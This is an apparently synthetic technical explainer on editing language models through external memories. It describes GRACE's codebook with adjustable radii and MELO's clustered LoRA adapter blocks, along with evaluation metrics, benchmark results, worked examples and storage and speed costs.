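# Editing language models through an external memory: codebooks, vector databases and adapter pools

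## Correcting a model without changing its weights

Lifelong model editing means correcting the same deployed language model hundreds to tens of thousands of times as people find its errors. Each correction, called an edit, pairs an input with the output the model should give. Some methods make an edit by changing the model's weights, the billions of numbers learned in training. Others leave the weights unchanged and store the edit in an external memory, which the system checks whenever a new input resembles one already corrected.

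Deployed models state falsehoods, reproduce biases and become outdated, and retraining costs too much to do often. *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) puts the training of Meta's LLaMA at 21 days on 2,048 graphics processors and over $2.4 million. A lookup table of corrected answers costs almost nothing, but it fails when a question is slightly reworded, as *Transformer-Patcher* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2023) points out.

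Writing each edit into the weights tends to fail over long sequences, because the edits share the same weights with each other and with everything else the model knows. ROME changes one matrix in one layer for each fact, while MEMIT spreads many facts over several layers. *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025) tested both on real changes to the Wikidata knowledge base and found that they collapsed within the first few hundred updates. *AlphaEdit* (2024) confines each change to directions that a sample of existing knowledge does not use, so that in theory the old knowledge stays intact. In practice hardly any direction is wholly unused, and AlphaEdit treats the faintly used ones as free. According to *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026), every edit therefore disturbs the old knowledge slightly, and these disturbances add up. *Reproducibility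 Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) confirmed that after 2,000 edits Llama3-8B rated the new answer above the old one in 99% of cases. After 5,000 edits the figure was 49%, no better than chance.

Newer weight editors hold up over more edits. Liu and colleagues report that after 10,000 edits to a Llama 3 model, BetaEdit still produced the right answer for 97% of edits on one standard test set and 73% on another. *UltraEdit* (2025) describes an editor that becomes more stable as edits accumulate. *More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) attributes this effect to a running normalization of the gradients behind each update. The record of MEMIT, an older editor, is mixed: *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (Singh, 2026) found ROME ruined after 25 edits but saw no such collapse in MEMIT. Side effects remain a problem. In tests reported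 in *HoReN* (Fang, Xie and Ran, 2026), UltraEdit scored only 0.42 out of 1 for leaving unrelated answers unchanged over 10,000 edits. An external memory has a structural advantage here because an input that matches no stored edit goes through the original model. Removing an edit can also be as easy as deleting an entry.

### Layers, hidden states and feed-forward blocks

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, typically a list of a few thousand numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which revises the vectors from the layer below based on the surrounding tokens. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state. The model uses the last token's hidden state at the top layer to choose the next token.

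Inside a layer, a part called attention moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block then works on each token's vector separately. The block consists of two matrices, $K$ and $V$, with a simple nonlinear function between them. For an incoming vector $q$, and leaving out some constants, it computes

$$a = \text{Act}(q \cdot K), \qquad \text{FFN}(q) = a \cdot V$$

Like earlier researchers, Huang and colleagues interpret this as a memory. Each column of $K$ is a pattern, or key, and the corresponding entry of $a$ measures how strongly $q$ matches it. The block adds the corresponding row of $V$, called the value, to its output in proportion to the match. ROME overwrites values inside this built-in memory. Many external memories also use keys and values but store their own pairs in a separate list.

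Inputs with similar meanings tend to have nearby hidden states. "Who wrote Hamlet?" and "Name the author of Hamlet" call for the same answer, which the upper layers can produce more easily if both questions reach them as similar vectors. Training encourages this similarity but doesn't require it. Hidden states also reflect wording and sentence length, so two phrasings of one question can be further apart than someone editing the model would like.

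### What an external memory needs

The designer of an external memory has to decide what to store, how to match a new input to the right entry, and when the system should ignore the memory.

In the simplest design, each entry holds a key and a value. The key is the hidden state of the edited input at some chosen layer. The value is whatever corrects the output: a replacement vector for that layer, or the index of a small trainable module. A list of such entries attached to one layer is a codebook. When a new input arrives, the system computes its hidden state $h$ at the same layer and looks for the nearest key. That search always returns something, however remote, so without a further check every question would receive somebody's correction. The check is usually a distance limit, the radius. If $k_i$ is the nearest key, $v_i$ its value (here a replacement vector), $\epsilon_i$ its radius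 and $f$ the original layer, then

$$h_{\text{out}} = \begin{cases} v_i & \text{if } d(h, k_i) < \epsilon_i \\ f(h) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $d$ measures distance. The lower branch is deferral: no stored edit is close enough, and the original model answers. Most of the difficulty sits in $\epsilon_i$. A small radius misses rephrasings of the edited question, and a large one catches questions that have nothing to do with it. Some systems replace the distance search with a router, a small learned network that chooses which modules process an input.

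Two precursors implement this scheme in very different ways. SERAC, introduced in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022), stores edits as text. It trains a scope classifier to estimate whether a new input falls under one of the edits, and if so, a second, smaller model answers in place of the original. T-Patcher, by Huang and colleagues, adds one neuron to the last feed-forward block for each mistake, or for each wrong token when the model writes text. Each neuron amounts to one extra key and value and is trained to stay inactive on other inputs.

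### Reliability, generalization and locality

In an example from Mitchell and colleagues, the edit pairs the question "Who is the Sun Public License named after?" with the answer "Sun Micro Devices". This answer is false, since the license is named after Sun Microsystems. Test sets often use invented answers because a model that gives one can only have got it from the edit.

Reliability is the share of past edits that the model still answers correctly after all the edits are in place. Here the test repeats the question word for word. Generalization is the share of rephrasings that get the corrected answer, such as "The Sun Public License has been named for whom?" For $N$ edits with inputs $x_t$, rephrasings $x'_t$ and target answers $y_t$, and with $f_N$ for the model after the last edit, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Serial Lifelong Editing via Mixture of Knowledge Experts*, compute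 them as

$$\text{Rel} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[f_N(x_t) = y_t], \qquad \text{Gen} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[f_N(x'_t) = y_t]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets holds and 0 if it does not.

Locality is the degree to which an edit leaves the model's behaviour on unrelated inputs unchanged. An unrelated question such as "What continent is Mount Whillans found on?" should get the same reply as before the edit, right or wrong. *MELO* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) defines locality this way, as agreement with the original model, but its experiments measure accuracy on unrelated data. Hartvigsen and colleagues also measure accuracy, which they call the test retention rate (TRR). The two measures give very different numbers. Suresh and Hariharan found that Llama3-8B had 32% accuracy on one question set before any edit, so an editor that left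 every answer unchanged would score 32% on accuracy and 100% on agreement.

Reliability, generalization and locality are only meaningful together, because a method can score perfectly on some of them and fail on the rest. An empty memory has perfect locality even though it corrects nothing. A lookup table has perfect reliability and locality, but its generalization is about zero.

The timing of the test also matters. Huang and colleagues tested each edit immediately and again after the whole sequence of edits. Ordinary fine-tuning of a model's last layer on a fact-checking task fixed every error at first, but only 59% of the fixes still worked at the end. This loss is called forgetting, and it happens when a later edit overwrites, deletes or displaces an earlier one.

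### Low-rank adapters

A replacement vector is the smallest thing a memory can store for an edit. Several methods store a LoRA adapter instead (the name is short for low-rank adaptation), a small trainable correction to one of the model's weight matrices. Let $W_0$ be a frozen matrix with $m$ rows and $d$ columns. The adapter consists of two thin matrices, $B$ with $m$ rows and $r$ columns and $A$ with $r$ rows and $d$ columns, and the layer uses

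$$W = W_0 + BA$$

in place of $W_0$, usually with a constant scaling factor in front of $BA$. The inner width $r$ is the rank. Training starts with $B$ at zero, so a fresh adapter changes nothing, and only $A$ and $B$ ever move. Taking the adapter away restores the original model exactly.

One adapter has $r(m + d)$ parameters. For a square matrix of width 4,096, which is common in models with seven or eight billion parameters, a rank-8 adapter has $8 \times 8{,}192 = 65{,}536$ parameters, while $W_0$ has 16.8 million. The adapter is 0.4% of the size of the matrix but sixteen times the size of a replacement vector of the same width. An editor that adapts several matrices for each edit needs a separate adapter for each matrix.

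### The test sets

Much of the evidence on lifelong editing comes from five datasets. The most widely used is zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction), a set of factual questions. Its rephrasings come from machine-translating the questions into another language and back, and each edit comes with a question outside its scope, called a locality question. CounterFact pairs true statements with deliberately false targets, such as a city other than Paris as the capital of France. Suresh and Hariharan consider it the harder of the two because its locality questions repeat the edited question for a closely related subject, where an edit is most likely to change the answer by mistake.

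Hartvigsen and colleagues set up two further tests using authentic mistakes. In SCOTUS, a model sorts US Supreme Court documents into 11 topics under rules that changed over the decades. They trained BERT, a small language model, on cases from 1946 to 1982. It classified only 55% of 931 later cases correctly, and the edits correct the rest. The hallucination test starts from 238 short biographies written by GPT-3. Its 1,392 edits replace inaccurate sentences with the corresponding ones from Wikipedia, while 592 sentences that were already accurate should stay as they are. The edits are applied to GPT2-XL and scored by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model (lower is better). Before editing, perplexity was 132.7 on the corrected sentences and about 16 on ordinary web text.

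WikiBigEdit is far larger, with 506,035 question-answer pairs that Thede and colleagues built from the differences between successive Wikidata snapshots from February to July 2024. They also tested a simple external memory that stores the pairs as text and adds the two closest ones to the prompt. It beat every editor they tested and got 79% of rephrased questions right, but it took up to twice as long to answer.

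These sets test deferral less well than one might expect. Singh took 1,689 questions from three collections, including CounterFact, and tried every action open to a memory-based editor on each. Ignoring the memory was never the only action that worked, because every question concerned an edited fact. When Singh withheld the relevant edit for half of the questions, deferral was the best action for some. Locality questions fill part of this gap, but an editor can easily tell that an edit about a software licence is irrelevant to a question about Mount Whillans. A better test is to ask about the same subject as the edit, but about a fact the edit doesn't cover.

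### Separate or shared storage

Designers of an external memory must also decide whether to store each edit separately. GRACE stores one vector per edit, with an adjustable radius, and MELO stores small adapters that it finds through a clustered index. Training a new entry doesn't change the old ones, but the memory grows with the number of edits. Fang and colleagues count about 4.08 million extra parameters per thousand edits for their codebook, HoReN. A pool of adapters grows faster. At rank 8, 256 adapters have as many parameters as the 4,096-by-4,096 matrix they correct, and 10,000 have 655 million, nearly a tenth of a seven-billion-parameter model.

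When edits share parameters, the memory can stay a fixed size instead of growing without limit. ELDER has a fixed pool of adapters and a router, and WISE writes its edits into a side memory, a trainable copy of some of the model's weights. Fang and colleagues estimate that WISE takes up less space than HoReN from about 14,000 or 15,000 edits onwards. But edits that share parameters can damage one another, which is also the problem with weight editing. On WikiBigEdit, Thede and colleagues found that WISE got steadily worse over the first 10,000 updates, until it performed little better than the unedited model. Cheng and colleagues describe a related fault that occurs when WISE divides its edits among several side memories. Two answers to the same question, such as the football world champions of different years, can be stored in different memories, and the router may pick the memory with the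 outdated answer.

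## GRACE: one vector per edit, with an adjustable radius

GRACE (General Retrieval Adaptors for Continual Editing) is close to the simplest codebook that works. Hartvigsen and colleagues presented it at NeurIPS in 2023. To make an edit, GRACE needs only the input that the model got wrong and the answer it should have given. Many other editing methods of the time also required rephrasings of each edit, a collection of practice edits or samples of the model's training data, and someone who runs a model trained elsewhere often has none of these.

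### The codebook and its deferral rule

GRACE attaches its codebook to one layer, $l$, of the frozen model. The keys are hidden states that enter this layer, and a value replaces $h^l$, the hidden state that leaves it. Each entry also stores the answer it was made for.

Deferral follows the formula given earlier, with Euclidean distance. The rule checks only the radius of the nearest key, so an input inside one key's wide radius can still go to the original model if it falls outside the narrower radius of a nearer key.

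The "layer" can be a single matrix. In the experiments on T5, a question-answering model with 60 million parameters, GRACE wraps the second matrix of a feed-forward block. This matrix takes 1,024 numbers and returns 512, so each key has 1,024 numbers and each value has 512.

### Training a value

A new value starts as random numbers between 0 and 1. GRACE runs the edited input $x_t$ through the model with $v$ in place of $h^l$ and measures how improbable the correct answer $y_t$ is:

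$$\mathcal{L}(v) = -\log P_f(y_t \mid x_t,\; h^l = v)$$

It then works backwards through the upper layers to find how each number in $v$ should change to lower this loss, adjusts $v$, and repeats the cycle up to 100 times. Hartvigsen and colleagues used the Adam optimizer with a learning rate of 1.0, a hundred times the rate that worked best for fine-tuning. They found they needed such large steps because GRACE influences the output only through the vector it replaces at one layer. For questions and court documents, they stopped training once the answer was right. An edit to GPT2-XL took 0.13 seconds on average, half the time of ordinary fine-tuning.

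A layer processes one vector per token, so GRACE needs a rule for which vectors to replace. In a classifier, replacing every token's vector with the stored value works well. In a model that generates text, GRACE replaces only the vector of the prompt's last token. The upper layers turn this vector into the first word of the answer, and later words depend on it through attention, so it may have to encode the information for a whole sentence.

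Hartvigsen and colleagues tested this choice in T5 by replacing the last input token, all input tokens or all tokens. In block 2, an early block, replacing only the last input token worked best, mainly because it did the least damage to unrelated answers. In block 7 the ranking reversed, but many edits there failed under every option. Starting $v$ from the layer's own output instead of random numbers made almost no difference in block 2.

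If training fails, the codebook contains a key with a useless value, and the same question will need correcting again. Fang and colleagues may have run into this problem with SEA-LION, a model with 32 billion parameters. GRACE's reliability there was 0.46 after 100 edits and 0.43 after 1,000, so the accumulation of edits is very unlikely to be the cause. Their own method, HoReN, also stores one vector per edit and reached 1.00 on the same model. One vector is evidently enough for short answers, and the fault more likely lies in how GRACE trains it or in the fact that GRACE replaces the layer's output, while HoReN adds to it. One vector may not be enough for long passages. *WISE* (2024) reports mediocre results for GRACE on a test with corrected biographies and suggests that so few trainable numbers cannot fit long texts well.

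### Adding, expanding and splitting

To decide whether a new edit needs its own entry, GRACE first measures the distance $d$ from the edit's hidden state to the nearest key, whose radius is $\epsilon_i$. All entries start with the same radius, $\epsilon_0$. If $d$ exceeds $\epsilon_i + \epsilon_0$, a new entry would not overlap with the nearest one. Otherwise the two would overlap, and GRACE compares their answers.

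| Situation | Operation | Change to the codebook |
|---|---|---|
| Codebook empty, or $d > \epsilon_i + \epsilon_0$ | Add | New key with its own value and radius $\epsilon_0$ |
| $d \le \epsilon_i + \epsilon_0$, same answer | Expand | $\epsilon_i$ grows by $\epsilon_0$; no new key |
| $d \le \epsilon_i + \epsilon_0$, different answer | Split | $\epsilon_i$ becomes $d/2$; new key with its own value and radius $d/2$ |

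An invented example shows how the three operations interact. Suppose hidden states are single numbers instead of vectors, and the initial radius is 1.

The first edit arrives at 0, and its answer is A. The codebook is empty, so GRACE adds a key at 0 with radius 1.

The second edit arrives at 1.5, and its answer is also A. Because the answers match and the distance to the key at 0 is 1.5, which is less than $1 + 1 = 2$, GRACE expands that key's radius to 2. An input at 1.5 now gets the answer A without having a key of its own.

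The third edit arrives at 2.4, with answer B. Its distance from the key at 0 is less than $2 + 1 = 3$, but the answers differ, so GRACE splits. It shrinks the radius of the key at 0 to 1.2 and adds a key at 2.4 with the same radius.

If someone now repeats the second question, its hidden state of 1.5 is closer to the key at 2.4 (a distance of 0.9) than to the key at 0 (a distance of 1.5), so GRACE retrieves B. The third edit has undone the second, although GRACE never changed the value that produces A.

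The second edit is lost because GRACE recorded it only as a wider radius around a different point, and the split shrank that radius. On a line, an absorbed edit loses its correction whenever it lies further from its key than half the distance from that key to the conflicting edit. It then gets either the wrong correction or none. If the third edit had arrived at −2.4, the input at 1.5 would have fallen outside both radii, and the original model would have repeated its old mistake. In a space with a thousand dimensions, getting no correction is probably the more common outcome, since two edits seldom lie in the same direction from a key.

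Hartvigsen and colleagues describe expansion in two slightly different ways. Their algorithm adds the initial radius to the current one, but in their text the radius grows to include the new input. The second version, which Fang and colleagues used in their tests, would give a radius of 1.5 in the example. The third edit would still be close enough to cause a split ($2.4 < 1.5 + 1$), and the second edit would still be lost.

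Splitting is meant to shrink radii, but it can also widen one. Suppose that earlier conflicts have cut a key's radius to 0.2, and an edit with a different answer arrives at a distance of 1.1. That is within $0.2 + 1$, so GRACE sets both radii to 0.55. The old key now covers inputs that the earlier conflicts had excluded.

### Three streams of errors

Hartvigsen and colleagues tested GRACE on three streams: zsRE questions with T5, SCOTUS court documents with BERT, and the corrected biographies of the hallucination test with GPT2-XL. The initial radius was 0.5 for the questions and 1.0 for the other two. They compared it with these methods:

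- fine-tuning one layer on each error as it arrives;
- the same with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which discourages changes to weights that mattered for earlier data;
- the same with periodic retraining on all past edits;
- MEND, in which a second network converts each error into a weight change;
- Defer, a simplified SERAC, in which one small network decides whether to replace the layer's output and another predicts the replacement;
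- Memory, which blends 50 learned vectors instead of looking up the nearest key;
- ROME, on GPT2-XL only.

In the table below, "unrelated" is performance on the model's original test data and "edits" is performance on past edits, both measured after the whole stream. Questions are scored by F1 (a measure of word overlap with the right answer) and court documents by accuracy, where higher is better, while biographies are scored by perplexity, where lower is better.

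| Method | Questions: unrelated | Questions: edits | Court: unrelated | Court: edits | Biographies: unrelated | Biographies: edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0.72 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 15.98 | 132.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 1,449.3 | 28.14 |
| Fine-tuning + EWC | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 1,485.7 | 29.24 |
| Fine-tuning + retraining | 0.27 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 2,394.3 | 35.34 |
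| MEND | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 1,369.8 | 1,754.9 |
| Defer | 0.72 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 8,183.7 | 133.3 |
| Memory | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 25.47 | 79.30 |
| ROME | – | – | – | – | 30.28 | 103.82 |
| GRACE | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 15.84 | 7.14 |

GRACE has the best balance in all three streams. Retraining on past edits preserves slightly more edits in the first two streams, but it ruins the answers to unrelated questions. Defer matches the unedited model on both question scores, which suggests it corrected almost nothing.

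MEND and SERAC normally train on practice edits before correcting real errors. Hartvigsen and colleagues made them learn from the stream of edits instead, because practice edits are often unavailable. The two methods' poor scores are therefore weak evidence of how they perform when practice edits are available.

The court documents were the hardest case for GRACE. Accuracy on the original test data fell from 0.99 to 0.81, a loss of about 165 of the 914 documents. Because GRACE leaves the weights unchanged, each of these documents must have fallen within the radius of some key and received another document's topic. The design of the test probably contributed to the drop. To sharpen the change in classification rules, the researchers had relabelled First Amendment and due process cases in the training data as civil rights, and union cases as economic activity, but the edits use the original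 labels. An old and a new First Amendment case may therefore be close together in the model but need different topics, and no radius can reliably separate them.

About 18% of the court edits were also wrong at the end. Training stopped once the model gave the right topic, so some of these edits probably worked at first and failed later. Splits are a likely cause, because there were only 11 topics and many of the documents were similar, but Hartvigsen and colleagues don't report how many splits occurred.

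A document needs an edit only if the current model misclassifies it, so the number of edits also shows how earlier edits affected later documents. The unedited BERT misclassified about 419 of the 931 documents. GRACE made 381 edits, so its earlier edits also corrected some later documents. MEND made 672 and Memory 780, so their edits created new errors.

For the biographies, a perplexity of 7.14 corresponds to an average probability of about 14% for each token of the corrected sentence, up from less than 1%. This is a large gain, but it doesn't show that GPT2-XL would write the corrected sentence unprompted, because perplexity measures each token's probability given that all the previous ones were right. Sentences that were accurate from the start became slightly less probable, with perplexity rising from 8.7 to 10.0.

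### Codebook size depends on repetition

GRACE stored the 1,000 zsRE edits in 137 keys, the 381 SCOTUS edits in 252 and the 1,392 biography edits in 1,341. The difference comes mostly from how often the same answer recurs. A value produces one answer, so a codebook that corrects every edit needs at least one key for each distinct answer. If $C$ is the number of keys and $y_1, \dots, y_N$ are the answers to $N$ edits, then

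$$|\{y_1, \dots, y_N\}| \;\le\; C \;\le\; N$$

The zsRE stream has 200 questions, each phrased five ways, and rephrasings of a question share an answer by design. For example, one key covers "What type of voice is Gemma Bosini?", "What kind of voice is Gemma Bosini?" and "What is the voice of Gemma Bosini?", all with the answer "soprano". The ratio of 7.3 edits per key therefore measures how well GRACE merges rephrasings, and a user whose edits are all separate facts should not expect the same ratio. The figure of 1,000 probably counts inputs rather than corrections, because Hartvigsen and colleagues note that some inputs needed no edit in a related experiment on the same stream.

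GRACE needed 252 keys for the court documents because long documents on the same topic can have very different hidden states. In principle, one key for each of the 11 topics could have been enough. In the biographies, nearly every corrected sentence is unique, so the codebook grew by almost one key per edit. It would grow at about the same rate with a stream of unrelated factual corrections.

Sharing a key also has drawbacks that the size of the codebook doesn't reflect. Questions about two soldiers who fought in the American Civil War may lie close together, and GRACE can cover both by expanding one key's radius. The wider radius may then include a question about a third soldier who fought in a different war. If someone later corrects the answer about the third soldier, GRACE splits the key and may lose one of the first two edits. Deleting a shared key also removes every edit that depends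 on it.

The storage itself is easy to compute. In T5 an entry has 1,024 numbers for the key, 512 for the value and one for the radius:

$$137 \times (1{,}024 + 512 + 1) = 210{,}569$$

This is 0.35% of the model's parameters. Hartvigsen and colleagues count 70,281 of these numbers ($137 \times 513$) as learnable, including the radii, although the rules above set the radii without training. The remaining two thirds are keys, which that count leaves out. If each of the 1,000 inputs had needed its own key, the codebook would have held 1.54 million numbers, or 2.6% of the model. Defer has a fixed 525,312 parameters, which a GRACE codebook in T5 exceeds at 342 entries.

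### Choosing the radius and the layer

The initial radius determines how far an edit reaches before any expansion. Hartvigsen and colleagues tested its effect in a longer experiment with T5. They took 1,000 zsRE questions with ten phrasings each, split the phrasings at random into 5,000 possible edits and 5,000 held-out questions, and ran GRACE until it had made 3,000 edits. They repeated this for different initial radii and for blocks 0, 2, 4 and 6 of the network. After each edit they measured performance on unrelated questions, past edits and the held-out phrasings.

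A radius of 0.1 preserved unrelated answers best but required many keys and missed more of the held-out phrasings. A radius of 3.0 covered more phrasings with fewer keys. Increasing the radius beyond 6.0 changed nothing.

The choice of block mattered at least as much as the radius. Blocks 2 and 4 did well on all three measures with both radii. Blocks 0 and 6 needed more keys and generalized worse, and block 6 did not generalize at all with small radii. This is probably because questions with the same meaning are closest together in the middle of the network, while early layers still reflect the wording and late layers begin to form the output. No single radius or block suits every model, so the user has to find both by experiment. The paper is inconsistent about the block used in the main zsRE experiment, which is block 4 in one appendix and block 7 in another.

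The number of keys levelled off over the 3,000 edits. Hartvigsen and colleagues take this as a sign that the radii adapt to the data. One would also expect it from a stream with only 1,000 different questions, where most later inputs rephrase earlier ones.

In a separate run with 1,000 inputs in block 4 and a radius of 0.1, the codebook grew to 547 keys. About 60% of the held-out phrasings fell within a key's radius, and the model answered most of those correctly. Generalization failed mainly because the other 40% matched no key and went to the original model.

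All of these tests used a very small model. In models with seven billion parameters or more, GRACE typically keeps its edits but misses most rephrasings, although published scores vary on how many. *MEMOIR* (2025) reports that GRACE scored 0.28 for generalization and 0.99 for reliability after 15,000 zsRE edits to LLaMA-3, whereas Fang and colleagues never measured generalization above 0.06 in their main zsRE tests. *WISE* suggests that GRACE misses rephrasings because, in models that generate text, a single token's hidden state may not represent the meaning of the whole question well.

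### Inference time

GRACE searches the codebook for every input, including the vast majority that match no edit. To measure the slowdown, Hartvigsen and colleagues made 5,000 edits to T5 with a radius of 0.1, chosen so that the codebook would grow quickly, and repeated the run ten times. Each run ended with about 4,500 entries. On average, the edited model took 1.32 times as long per input as the unedited one, and the slowdown did not increase as the codebook grew. A graphics processor compares the input with all keys in parallel, so the time stays about the same as long as the codebook fits in memory. The amount of computation still rises in proportion to the number of keys, but with 4,500 keys of 1,024 numbers each, it is too small to notice.

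Later measurements of GRACE's speed are less favourable. On LLaMA-3.1-8B with 1,000 edits, Fang and colleagues timed GRACE at 100 milliseconds per query and AlphaEdit at 30. AlphaEdit adds nothing to the model, so it should run at the unedited model's speed. On the 32-billion-parameter SEA-LION, GRACE took 330 milliseconds and AlphaEdit took 90. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also describes GRACE's overhead as non-negligible.

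The search alone can hardly explain a threefold slowdown. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the keys are feed-forward vectors of 14,336 numbers, so comparing an input with 1,000 keys takes about 14 million multiplications. Processing a single token takes about eight billion multiplications. Most of the extra time probably comes from the implementation, so a more efficient one could reduce the slowdown.

### Edits do not update what follows from them

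Hartvigsen and colleagues describe another limitation, which they call implication. Suppose a model gives swine flu as the latest pandemic in the United States, and an edit changes the answer to COVID. The model should then give swine flu as the second-to-last pandemic, but GRACE doesn't make this change.

A larger radius would not help. If the question about the second-to-last pandemic lies outside the radius, the original model gives its outdated answer. If it lies inside, GRACE retrieves the value trained to produce "COVID", which is also wrong. The only remedy within GRACE is a second edit for that question, and someone has to notice the error first.

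## MELO: small adapters found through a clustered index

GRACE stores one vector per entry, and that vector replaces the layer's output. MELO (Model Editing with Neuron-Indexed Dynamic LoRA) also looks up corrections by hidden state, but it retrieves a small LoRA adapter that adds to the layer's computation. Yu and colleagues published the method at AAAI in 2024, and their code builds on GRACE's.

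### One adapter cut into blocks

MELO attaches one LoRA module to each matrix it adapts and cuts the module into blocks, one for each batch of edits. Suppose there are $n$ blocks of rank $p$. The matrix $B$ then has $np$ columns, and $A$ has $np$ rows. Block $j$ consists of columns $(j-1)p+1$ to $jp$ of $B$ and the rows of $A$ with the same numbers. If $B_j$ and $A_j$ stand for these two slices, the whole module is the sum of its blocks:

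$$BA = \sum_{j=1}^{n} B_j A_j$$

MELO doesn't apply the whole sum to an input. When an input matches an edit from batch $j$, the layer uses only that batch's term:

$$W = W_0 + B_j A_j$$

With rank 2, the first batch has columns 1 and 2 of $B$ and rows 1 and 2 of $A$. The second batch has columns and rows 3 and 4, and the tenth has 19 and 20, so no two batches share parameters.

Later batches cannot overwrite earlier ones because, while MELO trains block $j$, the model's output depends only on the frozen weights and that block, so the gradient for every other block is exactly zero. The Adam optimizer carries momentum from step to step, so it could still change a block after its batch is finished, even with a zero gradient. The code that Yu and colleagues released prevents this by starting a new optimizer for each batch.

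Edits in the same batch share a block, so a block trained on 100 questions must still give each question its own answer. It can do this because its effect depends on the input. $A_j$ turns the incoming vector into $p$ numbers, and $B_j$ uses them to weight $p$ directions in the output, so two questions that produce different weights receive different corrections. MELO trains on the whole batch at once, so no later edit in the batch can overwrite an earlier one, but a block that is too small may not fit all the edits.

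The released settings differ a good deal between the three streams of errors that Hartvigsen and colleagues had used for GRACE:

| Stream and model | Edits per block | Rank of each block | Layer that supplies the keys | Layers with adapters | Initial cluster radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, T5-Small | 100 | 2 | 4 | 5 and 6 | 75 |
| Court documents, BERT | 50 | 4 | 4 | 9 to 11 | 0.1 |
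| Biographies, GPT2-XL | 4 | 2 | 35 | 36 and 37 | 0.5 |

Biographies need far more parameters than short answers. In GPT2-XL, each adapted matrix measures 1,600 by 6,400, so a rank-2 block across two matrices has $2 \times 2 \times 8{,}000 = 32{,}000$ parameters. Four edits share each block, which gives each edit 8,000 parameters. The 1,392 biography edits fill 348 blocks with 11.1 million parameters in total, about 0.7% of the model's size.

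The code creates all the blocks before the first edit arrives. It reserves 20 for the questions, enough for 2,000 edits, and anyone who expects more edits has to raise that number in advance. An unused block takes up storage but does not affect the output, because its part of $B$ starts at zero.

### Keys, clusters and conflicts

MELO finds the right block using what Yu and colleagues call an inner vector database. Each edit has its own entry, with the hidden state of the edited input's last token as the key and the number of the block that learned the edit as the value.

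The layer that supplies the keys lies below all the layers with adapters. MELO therefore chooses the block before an input reaches the first adapter, so a single pass through the model is enough. This order also keeps the keys valid, because an adapter in layer 5 cannot change a hidden state in layer 4. The same question produces the same key however many edits follow.

MELO groups the keys into clusters. Each cluster has a centre (the mean of its keys), a radius, and a label (the answer that all its edits share). The rules for a new edit follow GRACE's, with cluster centres in place of single keys. Let $d$ be the distance from the new key to the nearest centre, $R_i$ that cluster's radius and $R_0$ the initial radius.

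- **Add:** if there are no clusters yet, or $d > R_i + R_0$, the edit starts a new cluster with its own key as the centre and $R_0$ as the radius.
- **Expand:** if $d \le R_i + R_0$ and the answers match, the key joins the cluster. The centre moves to the new mean, and the radius adjusts to the enlarged cluster.
- **Conflict:** if $d \le R_i + R_0$ and the answers differ, the edit starts a new cluster, and both radii become half of $d$. MELO then deletes every key in the old cluster that now lies outside its radius.

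The example used for GRACE also shows the effect of the mean centre. Hidden states are again single numbers, and the initial radius is 1. The first two edits have answer A and hidden states 0 and 1.5. The third has answer B and hidden state 2.4. In GRACE, the third edit undid the second.

In MELO, the first two edits form a cluster with its centre at 0.75. The third edit is 1.65 from that centre. The clusters conflict, so MELO shrinks both radii to 0.825. Both A keys are 0.75 from their centre, so they stay within its radius. When someone repeats the second question, its hidden state of 1.5 is closer to the centre at 0.75 than to the one at 2.4, so MELO retrieves the right block.

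Moving the third edit to 2.0 reverses the outcome. It is now 1.25 from the centre, so the radii shrink to 0.625 and both A keys fall outside. MELO deletes both, while GRACE would have lost only the edit at 1.5. MELO loses the first edit too, even though it is further from the conflicting edit than the second, because two keys are always equally far from their mean. In a cluster of two, a conflict therefore deletes both edits or neither.

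An edited question outside the radius of its nearest cluster goes to the original model, whether or not its key is still in the database. The smaller radius has therefore already disabled the edit, and deleting the key mostly makes that loss permanent. If MELO kept the key, a later expansion might bring the edit back into range. After deletion, the adapter still contains what it learned, but no database entry leads to it.

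Shared blocks also make it hard to withdraw a single edit. An operator can delete its key, but the question may then match a rephrasing in the same cluster that points to the same block, and the model will keep giving the unwanted answer. Removing the edit from the block itself would mean retraining the block on the other edits in the batch.

### Searching in two stages

MELO first compares a new input's hidden state with the cluster centres. If the nearest centre is further away than its cluster's radius, MELO uses the original model without an adapter. Otherwise it finds the nearest key in that cluster and activates the block the key points to.

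The second stage is useful because edits in a cluster, though they all have the same answer, can arrive in different batches and so train different blocks. For example, "What type of voice is Gemma Bosini?" might be in the first batch and "What is the voice of Gemma Bosini?" in the seventh. They share the label "soprano" and probably a cluster, but the block from the seventh batch was trained on the second wording and may not work with the first. The nearest key is the best available guide to which block will work for a given wording.

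Searching by centre can retrieve the wrong block. In the example with the third edit at 2.4, suppose a rephrasing of the second question has a hidden state of 1.6. It is only 0.1 from the stored key at 1.5, but it is 0.85 from the centre of the A cluster and 0.8 from the centre of the B cluster, so MELO searches only the B cluster and retrieves the wrong block. A search through all the keys would have found the right one. This error is most likely with wide clusters, whose outer keys can lie closer to a neighbouring centre than to their own.

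Retrieving the wrong block in MELO is less certain to cause an error than retrieving the wrong vector in GRACE. A GRACE vector is the same for every input that retrieves it, so a classifier assigns all of those inputs the same topic. The correction from a MELO adapter still depends on the input, and a block trained on 50 court documents with several topics has to produce different topics for different documents. A document that activates the wrong block may therefore still get the right topic.

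### What clustering saves and what batching saves

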